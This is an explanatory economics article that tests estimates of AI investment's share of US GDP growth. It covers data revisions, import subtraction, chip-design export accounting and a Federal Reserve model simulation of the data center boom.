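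The share is even less stable over shorter periods. MishTalk's share of over 100% for the fourth quarter of 2025 used BEA's growth figure of 0.7%. BEA cut this to 0.5% in April, mainly because it revised investment down (BEA, *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income*, 2026). In September, it cut the figure again to 0.2%, or about $12 billion of growth. MishTalk's $74 billion of investment would be around six times that, though the $74 billion is also out of date because of the revision to investment.

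Furman's 92% for the first half of 2025 may have changed the most of the well-known estimates. At the time, BEA's growth figures for the two quarters averaged about 1.6%, so information processing equipment and software contributed roughly 1.5 points. After revisions, the average is about 2.0%. If the contribution stayed the same, the share falls to a little over 70%, and growth in the rest of the economy rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, which is still very slow.

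Anyone quoting a share of growth should therefore give the first and last quarter and the date of the data, and take the investment and growth figures from the same release. Dividing Wood's original 1.0 point by the newest growth rate would mix old and new data and miss the large revision to software. This mistake is easy to make because each BEA release replaces the figures in the online tables. Reproducing the 48% requires the August version, which BEA keeps in a separate archive.

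A simple test of any such percentage is to recalculate it with the period shifted one quarter earlier and one quarter later. If the share changes by ten points while the contribution in percentage points barely changes, the difference comes from growth in the rest of the economy. Wood's figure would fail this test, because if the contribution is held constant, the share is 37% for the period ending one quarter earlier.

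## How much remains after imports are subtracted

Wood's 48% includes the full price of every imported server. Economists who subtract imported equipment mostly find that AI investment added between about 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points a year to US growth in 2025 and 2026, compared with a point or more before the subtraction. For the four quarters Wood covered, that is probably between a fifth and a third of growth. Most of that share is probably software, the category with the weakest link to AI.

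### Why GDP subtracts imports

Buying an imported server doesn't change GDP, because its cost is added as investment and subtracted as imports. BEA could avoid the subtraction by counting only the American-made part of each purchase, but companies don't report how much of a server's price went to Taiwan, Mexico or Texas.

GDP growth is about the same as it would have been if companies had never ordered imported servers, because the servers are added in investment or inventories and subtracted as imports. People often read imports as a loss because they have their own line with a minus sign. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales* (2026) cited a forecast of only 1.4% growth for the second quarter of 2026 and attributed this to net exports, which took off 1.3 points as AI-related imports rose sharply. The Cato Institute (2026) gave a better description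 in April, when it wrote that imports of servers were fueling the investment boom.

Imports can accompany lower output when they replace American goods. If a company buys a Taiwanese server instead of one from a Texas factory, GDP is lower because the factory produces less, not because the accounts subtract imports. This substitution matters little for AI servers at present, because foreign factories make most of the chips and assemble most of the machines.

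*Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) explains why the boom raises imports so strongly. Each generation of AI equipment is much more powerful for its price than the one before, but companies benefit only if they keep buying the new machines. As long as the machines come from abroad, imports rise and fall with investment.

### A $100 billion example

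In his November 2026 analysis, Furman assumed that imports make up close to 90% of spending on computers, 80% of spending on communications equipment and about 10% of spending on construction. The table applies these shares to a hypothetical $100 billion data center project.

| | Spending | Import share | Imports | US production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | $70 billion | 90% | $63 billion | $7 billion |
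| Communications equipment | $10 billion | 80% | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Construction | $20 billion | 10% | $2 billion | $18 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | 73% | $73 billion | $27 billion |

If a company invests $100 billion in AI data centers and imports rise by $73 billion, GDP rises by $27 billion, or a little less than 0.1%. Construction is a fifth of the cost but two-thirds of the US production. If the company later spends another $100 billion replacing the computers in the same buildings, US production rises by only about $10 billion. The import share of AI investment could therefore increase as companies finish their buildings and keep buying chips.

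Furman used an import share of 75% for the actual mix of spending. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and imports supplied about 1 percentage point of that. He thinks the true import share could be higher.

Wood's 48% estimate counts software as well as equipment and buildings, and American programmers write most of the software that American companies buy. The import share of the three categories together must therefore be much lower than 75%. Applying a 75% share would reduce his estimate to 12%, which is too low.

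### Import-adjusted estimates

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, Bank of Italy, 2026) subtracts technology imports from investment in information processing equipment and software. It estimates that the remainder contributed 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to annualized growth in the first three quarters of 2025. The paper puts the average at around 20% of growth, although the rounded quarterly figures suggest about 15%. Household consumption contributed more than AI investment in all three quarters. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) estimated a contribution of about 0.3 points for the first half of that year.

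For 2025 as a whole, the research firm Morningstar estimated that AI investment contributed 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of the 2% growth in GDP, or 20–30% of it, depending on how investment in information technology equipment was measured. Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a Macro Force* (2026) reports this range. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) gives only the lower figure, and calls it a myth that AI's contribution is negligible. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, described AI investment's contribution in 2025 as "basically zero", as quoted in *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ To US Economic Growth Last Year*.

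Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve counted software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and their parts. According to Axios, these categories contributed about 0.75 percentage points to growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 before the subtraction and 0.14 points after it. In the first quarter of 2026, they contributed 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports, so the contribution before the subtraction was about 1.2 points. An earlier version of the calculation, reported in Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*, gave 0.63 points for the same quarter. It was made when BEA estimated that quarter's growth at 1.6% instead of 2.1%.

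Chinn's charts suggest a smaller remainder. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) compares investment in information equipment and software with imports of computers and semiconductors. Chinn concluded that the two roughly cancelled out, except in the second quarter of 2026. In November he repeated the comparison on Econbrowser using only computers and software, and wrote that imports offset the investment surge "to a large extent". He did not calculate a single figure for the remainder.

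James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the third quarter of 2026. AI investment again made a large contribution, but companies spent much of the money on imports, so its net contribution was "more modest". Hamilton attributed most of the pickup from the previous quarter to inventories. At the time, BEA estimated growth at 3.4%. It later raised the estimate to 4.3%, partly because of software, so the net contribution of AI investment may have been larger than it looked in October.

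According to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026), Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to add 0.2 points to GDP growth in 2027 excluding semiconductors, and 0.6 points including them. Goldman expects the spending excluding semiconductors to add 4.3 points to the growth of business investment. Business investment is about 14% of GDP, so this would add 0.6 points to GDP growth if none of the equipment were imported. The forecast of 0.2 points implies that imports subtract about two-thirds of that contribution, which fits Furman's import shares quite well.

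Some press reports give 0.1 points as Goldman's estimate. 方 (2026), in *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*, attributes the low figure to imported chips and servers. It may come from an earlier Goldman note by the economist Jessica Rindels, which 财联社's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026) covered in August. In that account, indirect effects such as higher electricity prices and displaced investment reduce AI's contribution to growth in 2026 by 0.1 points, so the figure is weak evidence about imports.

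| Estimate | Period | Contribution after imports (percentage points) | Share of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.2 to 0.6 by quarter | 15–20% |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics | First half of 2025 | About 0.3 | About 20% |
| Morningstar, in Marcuard Family Office | 2025 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 20–30% |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.14 | 28% |
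| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 | 35% |
| Knightley | Four quarters to mid-2026 | About 0.75 | 36% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Reuters | 2027 (forecast) | 0.2 without semiconductors | |

In Soto and colleagues' figures for the two quarters covered here, 45% of the gross contribution remained after imports were subtracted. Applying the same proportion to Wood's estimate would reduce it from 48% to about 22%. Knightley's 36% is considerably higher, and his price adjustment may explain part of the difference.

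### Which imports to subtract

Chinn subtracts all imports of computers and chips, while Knightley and the Federal Reserve economists subtract only net imports (imports minus exports). The choice matters because some chips enter the country more than once. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) describes how companies import chips from Asia, send them to Mexico for assembly and bring them back inside finished servers. Suppose a $40,000 chip arrives, leaves for Mexico at the same price and returns in a $50,000 server. Imports are $90,000, exports are $40,000 and investment is $50,000. Subtracting net imports from investment correctly leaves zero, while subtracting all imports leaves minus $40,000. Chinn's comparison therefore probably understates AI's contribution.

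The Federal Reserve estimate may have the opposite problem. Its basic formula for each category is

contribution ≈ share of GDP in the previous quarter × annualized real growth

with a small correction for compounding. BEA's trade tables do not separate computers for businesses from computers for households, and only the business purchases belong in investment. Soto and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the trade figures by a weight:

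weight = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

This weight is based on trade in all such goods, not just computers. Data centers account for much of the recent growth in computer imports, so businesses probably bought a larger share of these computers than the weight implies. With a weight of 0.6, for example, the full deduction for the first quarter of 2026 would have been 0.75 points instead of 0.45, and the contribution after imports about 0.4 points instead of 0.73.

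No trade category contains only AI equipment. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), who work at BEA, point out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that even the most detailed trade data group AI chips with other chips. Some imported semiconductors go into cars or medical devices, and subtracting them from AI investment makes the remainder too small. But computers account for only about half of AI-related imports, according to research by Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh, as described by Axios. The rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Subtracting only computers and chips misses most of these imports and makes the remainder too large.

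Price adjustments can also make the statistics show US production that didn't happen. Suppose companies import $100 million of servers one year and $150 million the next, with no American content. If the price index for investment shows no change, real investment rises by $50 million. If the import price index shows a 20% increase, real imports rise by only $25 million. Subtracting the imports then leaves a $25 million increase in measured US production, although none of the servers were made in the US.

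This problem could affect Knightley's estimate because he takes real investment from BEA but adjusts trade for inflation with a producer price index for electronic components. The monthly US trade deficit in computers, peripherals and semiconductors rose from $20 billion to more than $40 billion in two years. Chip prices rose steeply over the same period, so his adjustment removes a large part of that increase. That is correct if server prices rose as fast as chip prices, but if they rose more slowly, he subtracted too little and his 36% is too high.

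### Imports that arrive before their installation

A server can arrive in the country in one quarter and be installed in a data center in the next. BEA counts it as inventory in the meantime, so total GDP is still correct. But estimates of AI's contribution usually leave out inventories, so they are unreliable for single quarters. In the table's example, $10 billion of imported servers arrive in March, and a cloud company buys and installs them in May.

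| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Imports (subtracted) | −$10 billion | 0 |
| Inventories | +$10 billion | −$10 billion |
| Equipment investment | 0 | +$10 billion |
| Total effect on GDP | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment investment minus imports | −$10 billion | +$10 billion |

If equipment is imported in one quarter and counted as investment in the next, subtracting imports from investment makes it look as if AI lowered output in the first quarter and raised it in the second. Something like this probably happened in early 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues report that computer imports grew at an annualized rate of 236% in the first quarter of that year, while investment in computers grew at 104%. Companies were also importing goods early to avoid new tariffs. The low contribution of 0.3 points for that quarter may therefore partly reflect timing.

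Estimates over four quarters or more are safer, because most servers will have moved from the warehouse to the data center within that time. If some of the inventories that Hamilton noticed in the third quarter of 2026 were imported servers, AI's net contribution will look too small in that quarter and too large when companies install the servers.

### Software after the adjustment

Subtracting imports removes most of equipment's contribution to growth but almost none of software's. The trade category closest to software is computer services, which includes foreign subscriptions to AI models. Knightley puts its exports at about $22 billion a year and its imports at $19 billion.

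Wood's 48% corresponds to a contribution of about 1.0 percentage point. If software supplied 0.4 points of this and equipment and buildings supplied 0.6, then with an import share of 75%, equipment and buildings would contribute only 0.15 points to US production. Adding the 0.4 points for software would give 0.55 points, or about 26% of growth, with software making up nearly three-quarters of that contribution.

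Uncertainty about software matters much more after imports are subtracted than it does for the gross share. If AI caused only half of the increase in software investment, the import-adjusted contribution would fall to 0.35 percentage points, or 17% of growth. If AI caused none of it, the contribution would be 0.15 points, or about 7%. Furman's estimate of the effect of data centers on GDP is small partly because he leaves software out.

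Goldman's estimate of "basically zero" and Knightley's estimate of a third of growth can therefore both come from reasonable methods. Better trade data would not settle the disagreement, because economists would still have to decide how much software investment would have happened without AI.

### Chip designers' profits

The import deduction may also remove some American production. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays foreign companies to make them and usually sells them to foreign server manufacturers. Epoch AI argues that GDP misses most of the value Nvidia adds in this process.

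In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it abroad for $40,000. The buyer puts it in a server and sells the server to an American data center for $50,000. Nvidia adds $30,000 of value, and foreign companies add $20,000.

| | With Nvidia's value counted as an export | In the current accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | 0 |
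| Imports (subtracted) | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

The import price includes Nvidia's profit, so the accounts subtract it, but no export entry adds it back. Customs officials record no export because the chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it. Nvidia also doesn't license its designs to the manufacturer, so no payment for intellectual property appears. Phones that Apple sells in the United States don't have this problem because Apple adds its markup after they enter the country, so the import price excludes most of it.

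Epoch AI estimates that this gap lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. BEA confirmed to Epoch AI that it lacks data on such sales. International guidelines already recommended counting them as exports in 2014, when BEA considered the change and decided against it because of the missing data and objections to counting goods made overseas as American exports. New guidelines from 2025 make the recommendation more explicit, but adopting them could take years.

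The 0.3 points are a rough figure because Epoch AI uses the operating income that Nvidia reports in the United States to stand in for the missing value. This overstates the gap if Nvidia imports some chips at cost. Operating income also leaves out some of Nvidia's American expenses, which understates the gap. GDP already includes the cost of designing the chips, as research and development, but it misses the income from selling them.

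Only part of the 0.3 points belongs in the contribution of US AI investment, because Nvidia sells chips to data centers around the world. Its profit on a server in Frankfurt is American income from the AI boom, but not a result of investment in the United States. In the $100 billion example, only profits on the computers in that project count. If American chip designers earned 30% of the $63 billion import bill, the project would generate $46 billion of US production instead of $27 billion.

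Gross domestic income offers a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate, since it includes Nvidia's profits. If GDP growth were 0.3 points too low and nothing else were wrong, income would grow 0.3 points faster than GDP. In the second quarter of 2026 it grew 0.7 points faster in BEA's August data, but only 0.1 points faster after the revisions. Other errors in the two measures are large enough to hide a 0.3-point gap, so the comparison neither confirms nor refutes the estimate. How the accounts treat Nvidia's sales is more certain than how much that treatment lowers measured growth.

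### Chips and AI services that GDP may miss

Goldman Sachs has argued since 2025 that the statistics also miss investment in semiconductors. The bank estimated AI's full effect on the economy since 2022 at $160 billion (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*). According to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*, only $45 billion of that appeared in official GDP because the accounts treat semiconductors as intermediate inputs.

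Klein explains that BEA counts spending as investment only if the company will use the asset for more than a year. This excludes intermediate inputs, the materials and components that a company uses up in making another product. A chip inside a finished server is still counted, because the server's price includes it. But a cloud company may buy imported chips separately and have them installed in its own machines. If BEA treats these chips as components, it subtracts them as imports without counting them as investment. A $1 billion purchase would then lower measured GDP by $1 billion, even though US production had not changed.

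Goldman Sachs predicted in March 2025 that most investment in semiconductors and cloud computing would stay unmeasured unless BEA changed its methods (reproduced in Slashdot's *Goldman Sachs*, 2025). Epoch AI's data suggest that BEA records most finished servers. US investment in computers and net imports of computers have risen almost together, to about $400 billion a year each. If BEA were missing a large share of the servers, recorded investment would be far below imports. This comparison doesn't cover chips imported separately, so Goldman could still be right about those.

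The gap between Goldman's two forecasts for 2027 is hard to explain by missing investment alone. Including semiconductors raises business investment growth by one percentage point, which adds about 0.14 points to GDP growth, but the GDP forecast rises by 0.4 points. The higher figure must include some other adjustment, and the lower figure of 0.2 points is easier to compare with other estimates.

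Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey of the Peterson Institute, a Washington research organization, raise a broader objection. They treat AI as an industry with its own output, which they value at about $250 billion in 2025. They estimate that this output, adjusted for quality, grew by roughly 2,600% a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026). The growth came from expanding data centers, more efficient chips and, most importantly, better algorithms that produced more from the same chips.

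GDP already includes the $250 billion because, as Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out, it consists of market purchases. The dispute is about whether real output grew far more than the spending did. If AI had been 0.5% of GDP and had grown by 2,600%, it would have added 13 percentage points to one year's growth, but few people would say that Americans became 13% better off that year. A model that needs a tenth of the computing power to answer the same question costs less to run, but the answer is worth about as much to the user as before. The calculation is therefore better evidence of technical progress than of missing GDP.

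Measuring production directly would avoid the import problem, because each industry's value added is what it sells minus what it buys from others, so foreign equipment never enters the total. Carpinelli and colleagues did this for three technology industries: computer and electronics manufacturing, data processing and other information services, and computer systems design. These industries contributed 0.5 points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, a little more than the 0.3 and 0.6 points from investment minus imports. The higher figures include services that existing data centers sell, but also a lot of ordinary computing work.

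BEA could produce a more precise estimate by building a satellite account, a separate set of statistics for one part of the economy, as it has for tourism and the digital economy. Highfill and colleagues explain that BEA would have to define AI, pick out the relevant products and estimate the AI share of each. It would also need private data, because changing the government surveys would take many years.

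### Which figure answers which question

The gross share is the right figure for questions about spending, but the import-adjusted contribution is better for questions about American production and jobs. In the example, builders and electricians work on the $18 billion of construction, while most of the jobs making computers are abroad. Chip designers' profits count as American income, but they support far fewer jobs than the same amount of construction spending would.

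The difference matters for Wood's warning because cancelling the $100 billion project would directly reduce US production by only about $27 billion, or $46 billion including the assumed design profits. Imports do not protect the United States in the same way from a fall in share prices or losses on data center loans, because American shareholders and lenders have money in the whole project, including the imported servers.

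## What a model simulation says the economy would be without the boom

If a data center project were cancelled, the United States would directly lose the American production in it, but the electricians, lenders and suppliers would then look for other business. In November 2026 Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate where the economy would have ended up without the boom, after such adjustments. He found that the data center buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. When he included the rise in AI share prices, the effect was about 0.6%.

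### Why subtracting AI investment isn't enough

Many claims about AI and growth are based on subtracting AI spending from GDP and treating the rest as the economy without the boom. Edwards (2025), in *A huge chunk of U.S. GDP growth is being kept alive*, quoted Deutsche Bank analysts who thought the United States would have been "close to recession" that year without technology spending. Simple subtraction assumes that the workers and money used for AI would otherwise have been idle, and that the Federal Reserve would have set the same interest rates.

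Those assumptions are realistic in a deep slump, when there are plenty of spare workers and savings. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, explains that extra spending can then even raise other investment, because companies are readier to invest when the economy is stronger. Near full employment, extra spending reduces other investment, because borrowers compete for a limited supply of credit, interest rates rise, and some private projects are no longer worthwhile. Economists call this crowding out and usually discuss it as an effect of government deficits, but Krugman argues that a private spending boom has the same effect.

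Furman notes that the boom came when, by the Fed's own standards, nearly everyone who could be employed had a job and prices were rising too fast. In those conditions, data center developers must compete with other builders for resources such as air-conditioning contractors and construction equipment (Axios). Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro warned in August 2025 that AI spending could slow other industries (Ma, 2025, *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect*). His firm had also estimated that AI investment was adding more to growth than consumer spending was. Both can be true, because one industry can supply most of the growth in spending while holding back growth in others.

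### How the Federal Reserve's model works

Federal Reserve staff have used the model, FRB/US, for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. Economists estimated the coefficients in about 60 of them from decades of data. Some equations relate consumer spending to income and wealth, and others relate home building to interest rates. The model solves them together, so more data center construction raises incomes, which raises consumer spending, but higher output also raises interest rates, which reduces home building. The Fed publishes the code, so anyone can run it.

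Furman explains in *What If?*, his page on the method, that the model must first reproduce what actually happened. No equation fits the data perfectly, so each one gets an adjustment for every quarter, known as a tracking residual:

actual value = value from the equation + residual

Suppose the equation for home building gives $780 billion a year when builders actually spent $800 billion, leaving a residual of $20 billion. Furman then changes only data center spending, keeps all the residuals, and solves the equations again. If the home-building equation now gives $785 billion, adding the residual brings home building in the alternative history to $805 billion, so the boom's estimated effect is a $5 billion reduction in home building. Tariffs, oil prices and other events are the same in both histories, so they do not affect the comparison.

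Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, ran the simulations and wrote most of the page under Furman's direction. The results depend on a few choices that he discloses.

### Spending, interest rates and expectations

Furman defined the boom as spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP, or roughly $440 billion a year, by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that imports supplied 75% of it, so the boom directly added about 0.3% of GDP to US production.

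For interest rates he used the default in the public version of the model, an "inertial" policy rule. The Fed raises its rate when inflation is high or when output exceeds what the economy can sustain, but it does so gradually. In its usual form, the rule is:

new rate = 0.85 × last quarter's rate + 0.15 × desired rate

desired rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%) + output gap

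The neutral real rate is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. The output gap is the percentage by which GDP exceeds its sustainable level. If a boom raises the output gap by 0.6 percentage points and doesn't change inflation, the desired rate rises by 0.6 points, but the actual rate rises by only 0.09 points in the first quarter and about 0.29 points after a year. This is close to Furman's result, in which the buildout and the share price gains together raised the Fed's rate by about 0.35 points.

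The choice of interest rate rule can change a simulation's results a lot. In Furman's simulation of the 2017 tax cuts, GDP was about 1.6% higher by 2025 when the Fed kept to the rates it actually set. When it followed the inertial rule, the gain was at most 0.7%. The data center boom is only a little over two years old, so interest rates have had less time to offset it, and a different rule would probably change the simulation of the boom less.

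Furman also assumed that people form expectations from past patterns in the data. When a company's sales rise in the model, it expects them to follow their usual pattern. A new AI system does not lead it to invest more in anticipation of a richer economy in 2035.

FRB/US can also be run with forward-looking expectations, meaning that people correctly anticipate the model's future results. This made a moderate difference in Furman's simulation of a second stimulus program in 2009. The program raised GDP by 1.4% at its peak with backward-looking expectations and 1.8% with forward-looking ones. In the online version of the data center simulation, users can change this setting, the import share and the productivity growth that people expect from 2027.

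### What the simulation found

The table gives Furman's results as differences from an economy without the boom.

| Scenario | Date | GDP | Unemployment rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone | Third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 |
| Buildout and AI share price gains | Third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 |
| Buildout alone, extra spending steady at 1.6% of GDP | End of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 |
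| Buildout alone, extra spending growing by 0.5% of GDP a year | End of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 |

In the third quarter of 2026, companies were spending about $440 billion a year more than the trend, which raised the country's output by about $100 billion a year. The fall in unemployment corresponds to roughly 170,000 people.

If companies hold their extra spending at 1.6% of GDP, the level they were on track to reach by the end of 2026, its effect on GDP rises only from 0.3% to 0.45% over more than two years. The boom then adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, even though data center spending stays at a record level. If the extra spending instead keeps growing, it reaches 2.6% of GDP by the end of 2028, twice its level in the third quarter of 2026, and its effect on GDP more than doubles.

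All three results for the buildout alone are close to the value of its American content. A quarter of 1.3%, 1.6%, and 2.6% is about 0.3%, 0.4%, and 0.65%, respectively. In this model, the extra income that the boom creates and the spending that it displaces must therefore roughly cancel. Furman likewise attributes the small effect on GDP "almost entirely" to imports. Subtracting data center investment net of imports would have come close to the model's estimate, but this match is a result of the simulation and would not hold in every economy.

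### From 48% of growth to 0.3% of GDP

Wood's 48% is a share of one year's growth, while Furman's 0.3% is the total effect on the size of the economy since mid-2024. To make them comparable, the 0.3% can be spread over two and a quarter years, which gives about 0.13 percentage points a year. The next table shows roughly what accounts for the rest of Wood's contribution, using growth of 2.1% over his four quarters.

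| What the estimate includes | Contribution (percentage points a year) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| All information processing equipment, software and data centers (Wood) | 1.0 | 48% |
| Only computers, communications equipment and data centers, above trend | 0.58 | 28% |
| The same, after subtracting 75% for imports | 0.14 | 7% |
| The same, after the rest of the economy adjusts (Furman) | 0.13 | 6% |

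Excluding software and normal growth removes about 0.4 points, and subtracting imports removes another 0.4. Adjustments in the rest of the economy change almost nothing, and the difference between the last two rows is smaller than the rounding error in the 0.3%.

The comparison is approximate because Wood's figure covers the four quarters to mid-2026, while the other rows are averages since mid-2024. The buildout sped up during that time. If two-thirds of its effect on GDP came in the latest year, it contributed 0.2 points that year, or about 10% of growth. Adding the share price gains raises the average to about 0.27 points a year, or 13% of growth, if their whole effect also arrived after mid-2024.

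So both numbers can be right. By Wood's definition, nearly half of the growth in US spending was in categories that AI dominates. The economy would have grown at almost the same rate without the data centers, because most of the money spent on them went to foreign equipment.

### Whether AI has displaced other investment

Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen during the boom, from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman. This 0.7-point drop is about half the size of the 1.3-point rise in data center spending. That proportion is similar to his rough guess in 2025 that, without the boom, growth elsewhere might have replaced half of AI's contribution.

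Spending on nonresidential buildings other than data centers and power facilities has fallen in absolute terms, not only as a share of GDP. Furman calculated that, adjusted for construction costs, it fell by 13% in a year. Factory construction fell by 22%, and offices and warehouses by 13% each. Power construction, which includes oil and gas, rose by 6%, and some of that was probably for data centers.

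Home building fell too, at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey wrote that data center investment had squeezed it out. Equipment spending followed a similar pattern in late 2025. According to the Pantheon analyst Oliver Allen, cited in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026), spending on computers and communications equipment rose by 61% in the fourth quarter, presumably at an annual rate, while spending on other equipment fell by 17%. Allen called this decline "worryingly broad-based".

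Krugman makes the strongest case that AI caused the weakness. Since the beginning of 2023, he shows, business investment in information processing equipment and software has risen as a share of GDP while all other business investment has fallen. The technology boom of the 1990s did not have this effect, and other investment actually rose. He attributes most of the difference to foreign money, which flowed into the United States in the 1990s and paid for much of the extra investment. The reasoning uses an accounting identity:

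domestic investment = domestic saving + net inflow of money from abroad

The net inflow of foreign money roughly equals the trade deficit, and Furman found the overall trade balance about unchanged. The deficit in AI equipment had surged, but the rest of the deficit had shrunk. Di Giovanni (2026) of the New York Fed also concluded, in *Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?*, that the boom had not substantially affected the trade balance. If foreigners did not supply more money on balance, Americans must have saved more or invested less in other things. But this accounting identity holds whatever the cause, so it would also hold if other companies had cut their investment plans for their own reasons and AI companies had used the savings this freed.

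Several industries had reasons to weaken apart from the AI boom. The federal subsidies that had lifted semiconductor factory construction were running out, which probably explains much of the 22% fall in factory building. Offices had been losing tenants to remote work since 2020. Knightley attributes the weakness in home building to high mortgage rates and the rise in house prices after the pandemic. AI borrowing may have contributed to the mortgage rates, but it did not cause the earlier rise in prices.

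Tariffs are another likely cause, and Furman has simulated them in the same model. In the simulation, the tariffs of 2025 and 2026 had raised the Fed's rate by about 0.4 percentage points by mid-2026, slightly more than the 0.35 points from the AI buildout and share prices together. If high interest rates explain the fall in home building, tariffs contributed at least as much to it as AI did in this model. Over ten years, tariffs also hold back investment by making imported equipment more expensive.

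Unpredictable policy may have done further damage, since a company that doesn't know next year's tariffs has a reason to postpone building a factory. FRB/US doesn't include this effect. In *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, a set of slides for the Washington think tank the Economic Policy Institute, Josh Bivens asked whether AI or policy uncertainty was behind the weakness in other investment, but left the question open.

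Knightley may be right that technology spending displaced other investment, but the pattern he cites is weak evidence for it. In his data, investment outside technology began falling in the last quarter of 2024, when the AI buildout was only a few months old. The decline lasted six quarters and ended in early 2026, while AI spending was still climbing. If AI had been the main cause, the decline should have deepened as the boom grew.

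According to Edwards, Pantheon's Allen made a more limited claim in December 2025, writing that private fixed investment was rising only because of AI-related spending. This describes the data accurately and doesn't imply that AI caused other investment to fall. Allen also noted that companies' capital spending plans remained depressed. Companies outside technology may have seen little reason to expand, though high borrowing costs would also discourage such plans.

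Krugman points out that interest rates matter much more for buildings, which last for decades, than for chips, which lose their value within a few years. If AI displaced other investment mainly through higher interest rates, investment in buildings should have fallen most. The falls in investment in offices, warehouses and homes fit this explanation. The 17% fall in investment in other equipment fits less well, and tariffs or uncertainty may explain it better.

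The boom's effect on GDP depends on how much other investment AI displaced. If AI caused the entire fall in other investment, equal to 0.7% of GDP, and half of that investment would have been American-made, the loss would be about 0.35% of GDP, enough to cancel the data centers' direct contribution. Furman's simulation must include much less displacement, because its results are so close to the buildout's American content. Either the model understates displacement or most of the fall had other causes. The timing and the tariff simulation make the second explanation more likely.

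In the real economy, though, AI investment has almost certainly displaced some other activity. Carollo and colleagues found that AI demand had pushed up the prices of data center components such as memory chips, enough to raise the overall inflation rate. Krugman says the chip shortage is also hurting car and computer makers, and that data centers compete with other users for electricity. Furman himself lists supply chains, and shocks that affect industries differently, among the things FRB/US handles badly.

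### What the simulation leaves out

Furman excludes any increase in productivity, whether from companies using AI or from the data centers. He sees possible signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also found small effects so far, and concluded that the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the president of the St. Louis Fed described the data as inconclusive but the demand pressures from AI as real. Leaving out productivity gains therefore probably changes the result for 2026 only a little.

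Productivity gains from AI could matter much more for the paths to 2028. The consulting firm Oxford Economics expects generative AI to make the US economy about 3.5% more productive over the next decade, and cites other estimates of the long-run gain that range from around 1% to more than 12%. Spread evenly, a 3.5% gain would be about 0.35% a year, and one year of that would raise output as much as all the data center spending since mid-2024 has. Productivity gains would also last after construction stopped, while the effect of the spending would fade.

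The simulation also covers only part of AI investment, because Furman's definition leaves out software, research and power plants. Software is the most important omission, since most of it is American-made. If software investment adds 0.4 percentage points a year to growth and AI causes half of that, AI-driven software investment would raise GDP by about 0.4% over two years, before the rest of the economy adjusts. Adding that would more than double the simulation's 0.3%. Uncertainty about AI's share of software spending therefore matters more than most disputes about the model.

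FRB/US also has weaknesses that would affect any simulation. Furman says it "tends to show small responses to changes", partly because it includes offsetting effects that simpler methods miss. But its equations are based mostly on data from calm periods, so they may understate how strongly people react to large shocks. The model treats the financial system crudely and does not capture differences in how households respond.

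The weak link between economic activity and inflation in FRB/US could bias the result in the other direction. Furman notes that this weak link is why the model failed to predict the inflation of 2021 and 2022. If the boom raises inflation more than the model predicts, the Fed would raise interest rates further and the boom would add less to GDP. These biases may not cancel, so 0.3% is best read as a rough central estimate from one model.

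### Other estimates

In *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom's Impact*, Chinn (2026) recommended Furman's analysis as a "more general equilibrium view", in which prices, interest rates and different kinds of spending all adjust together. Most other estimates of AI's effect on the economy include fewer of these adjustments and tend to be larger.

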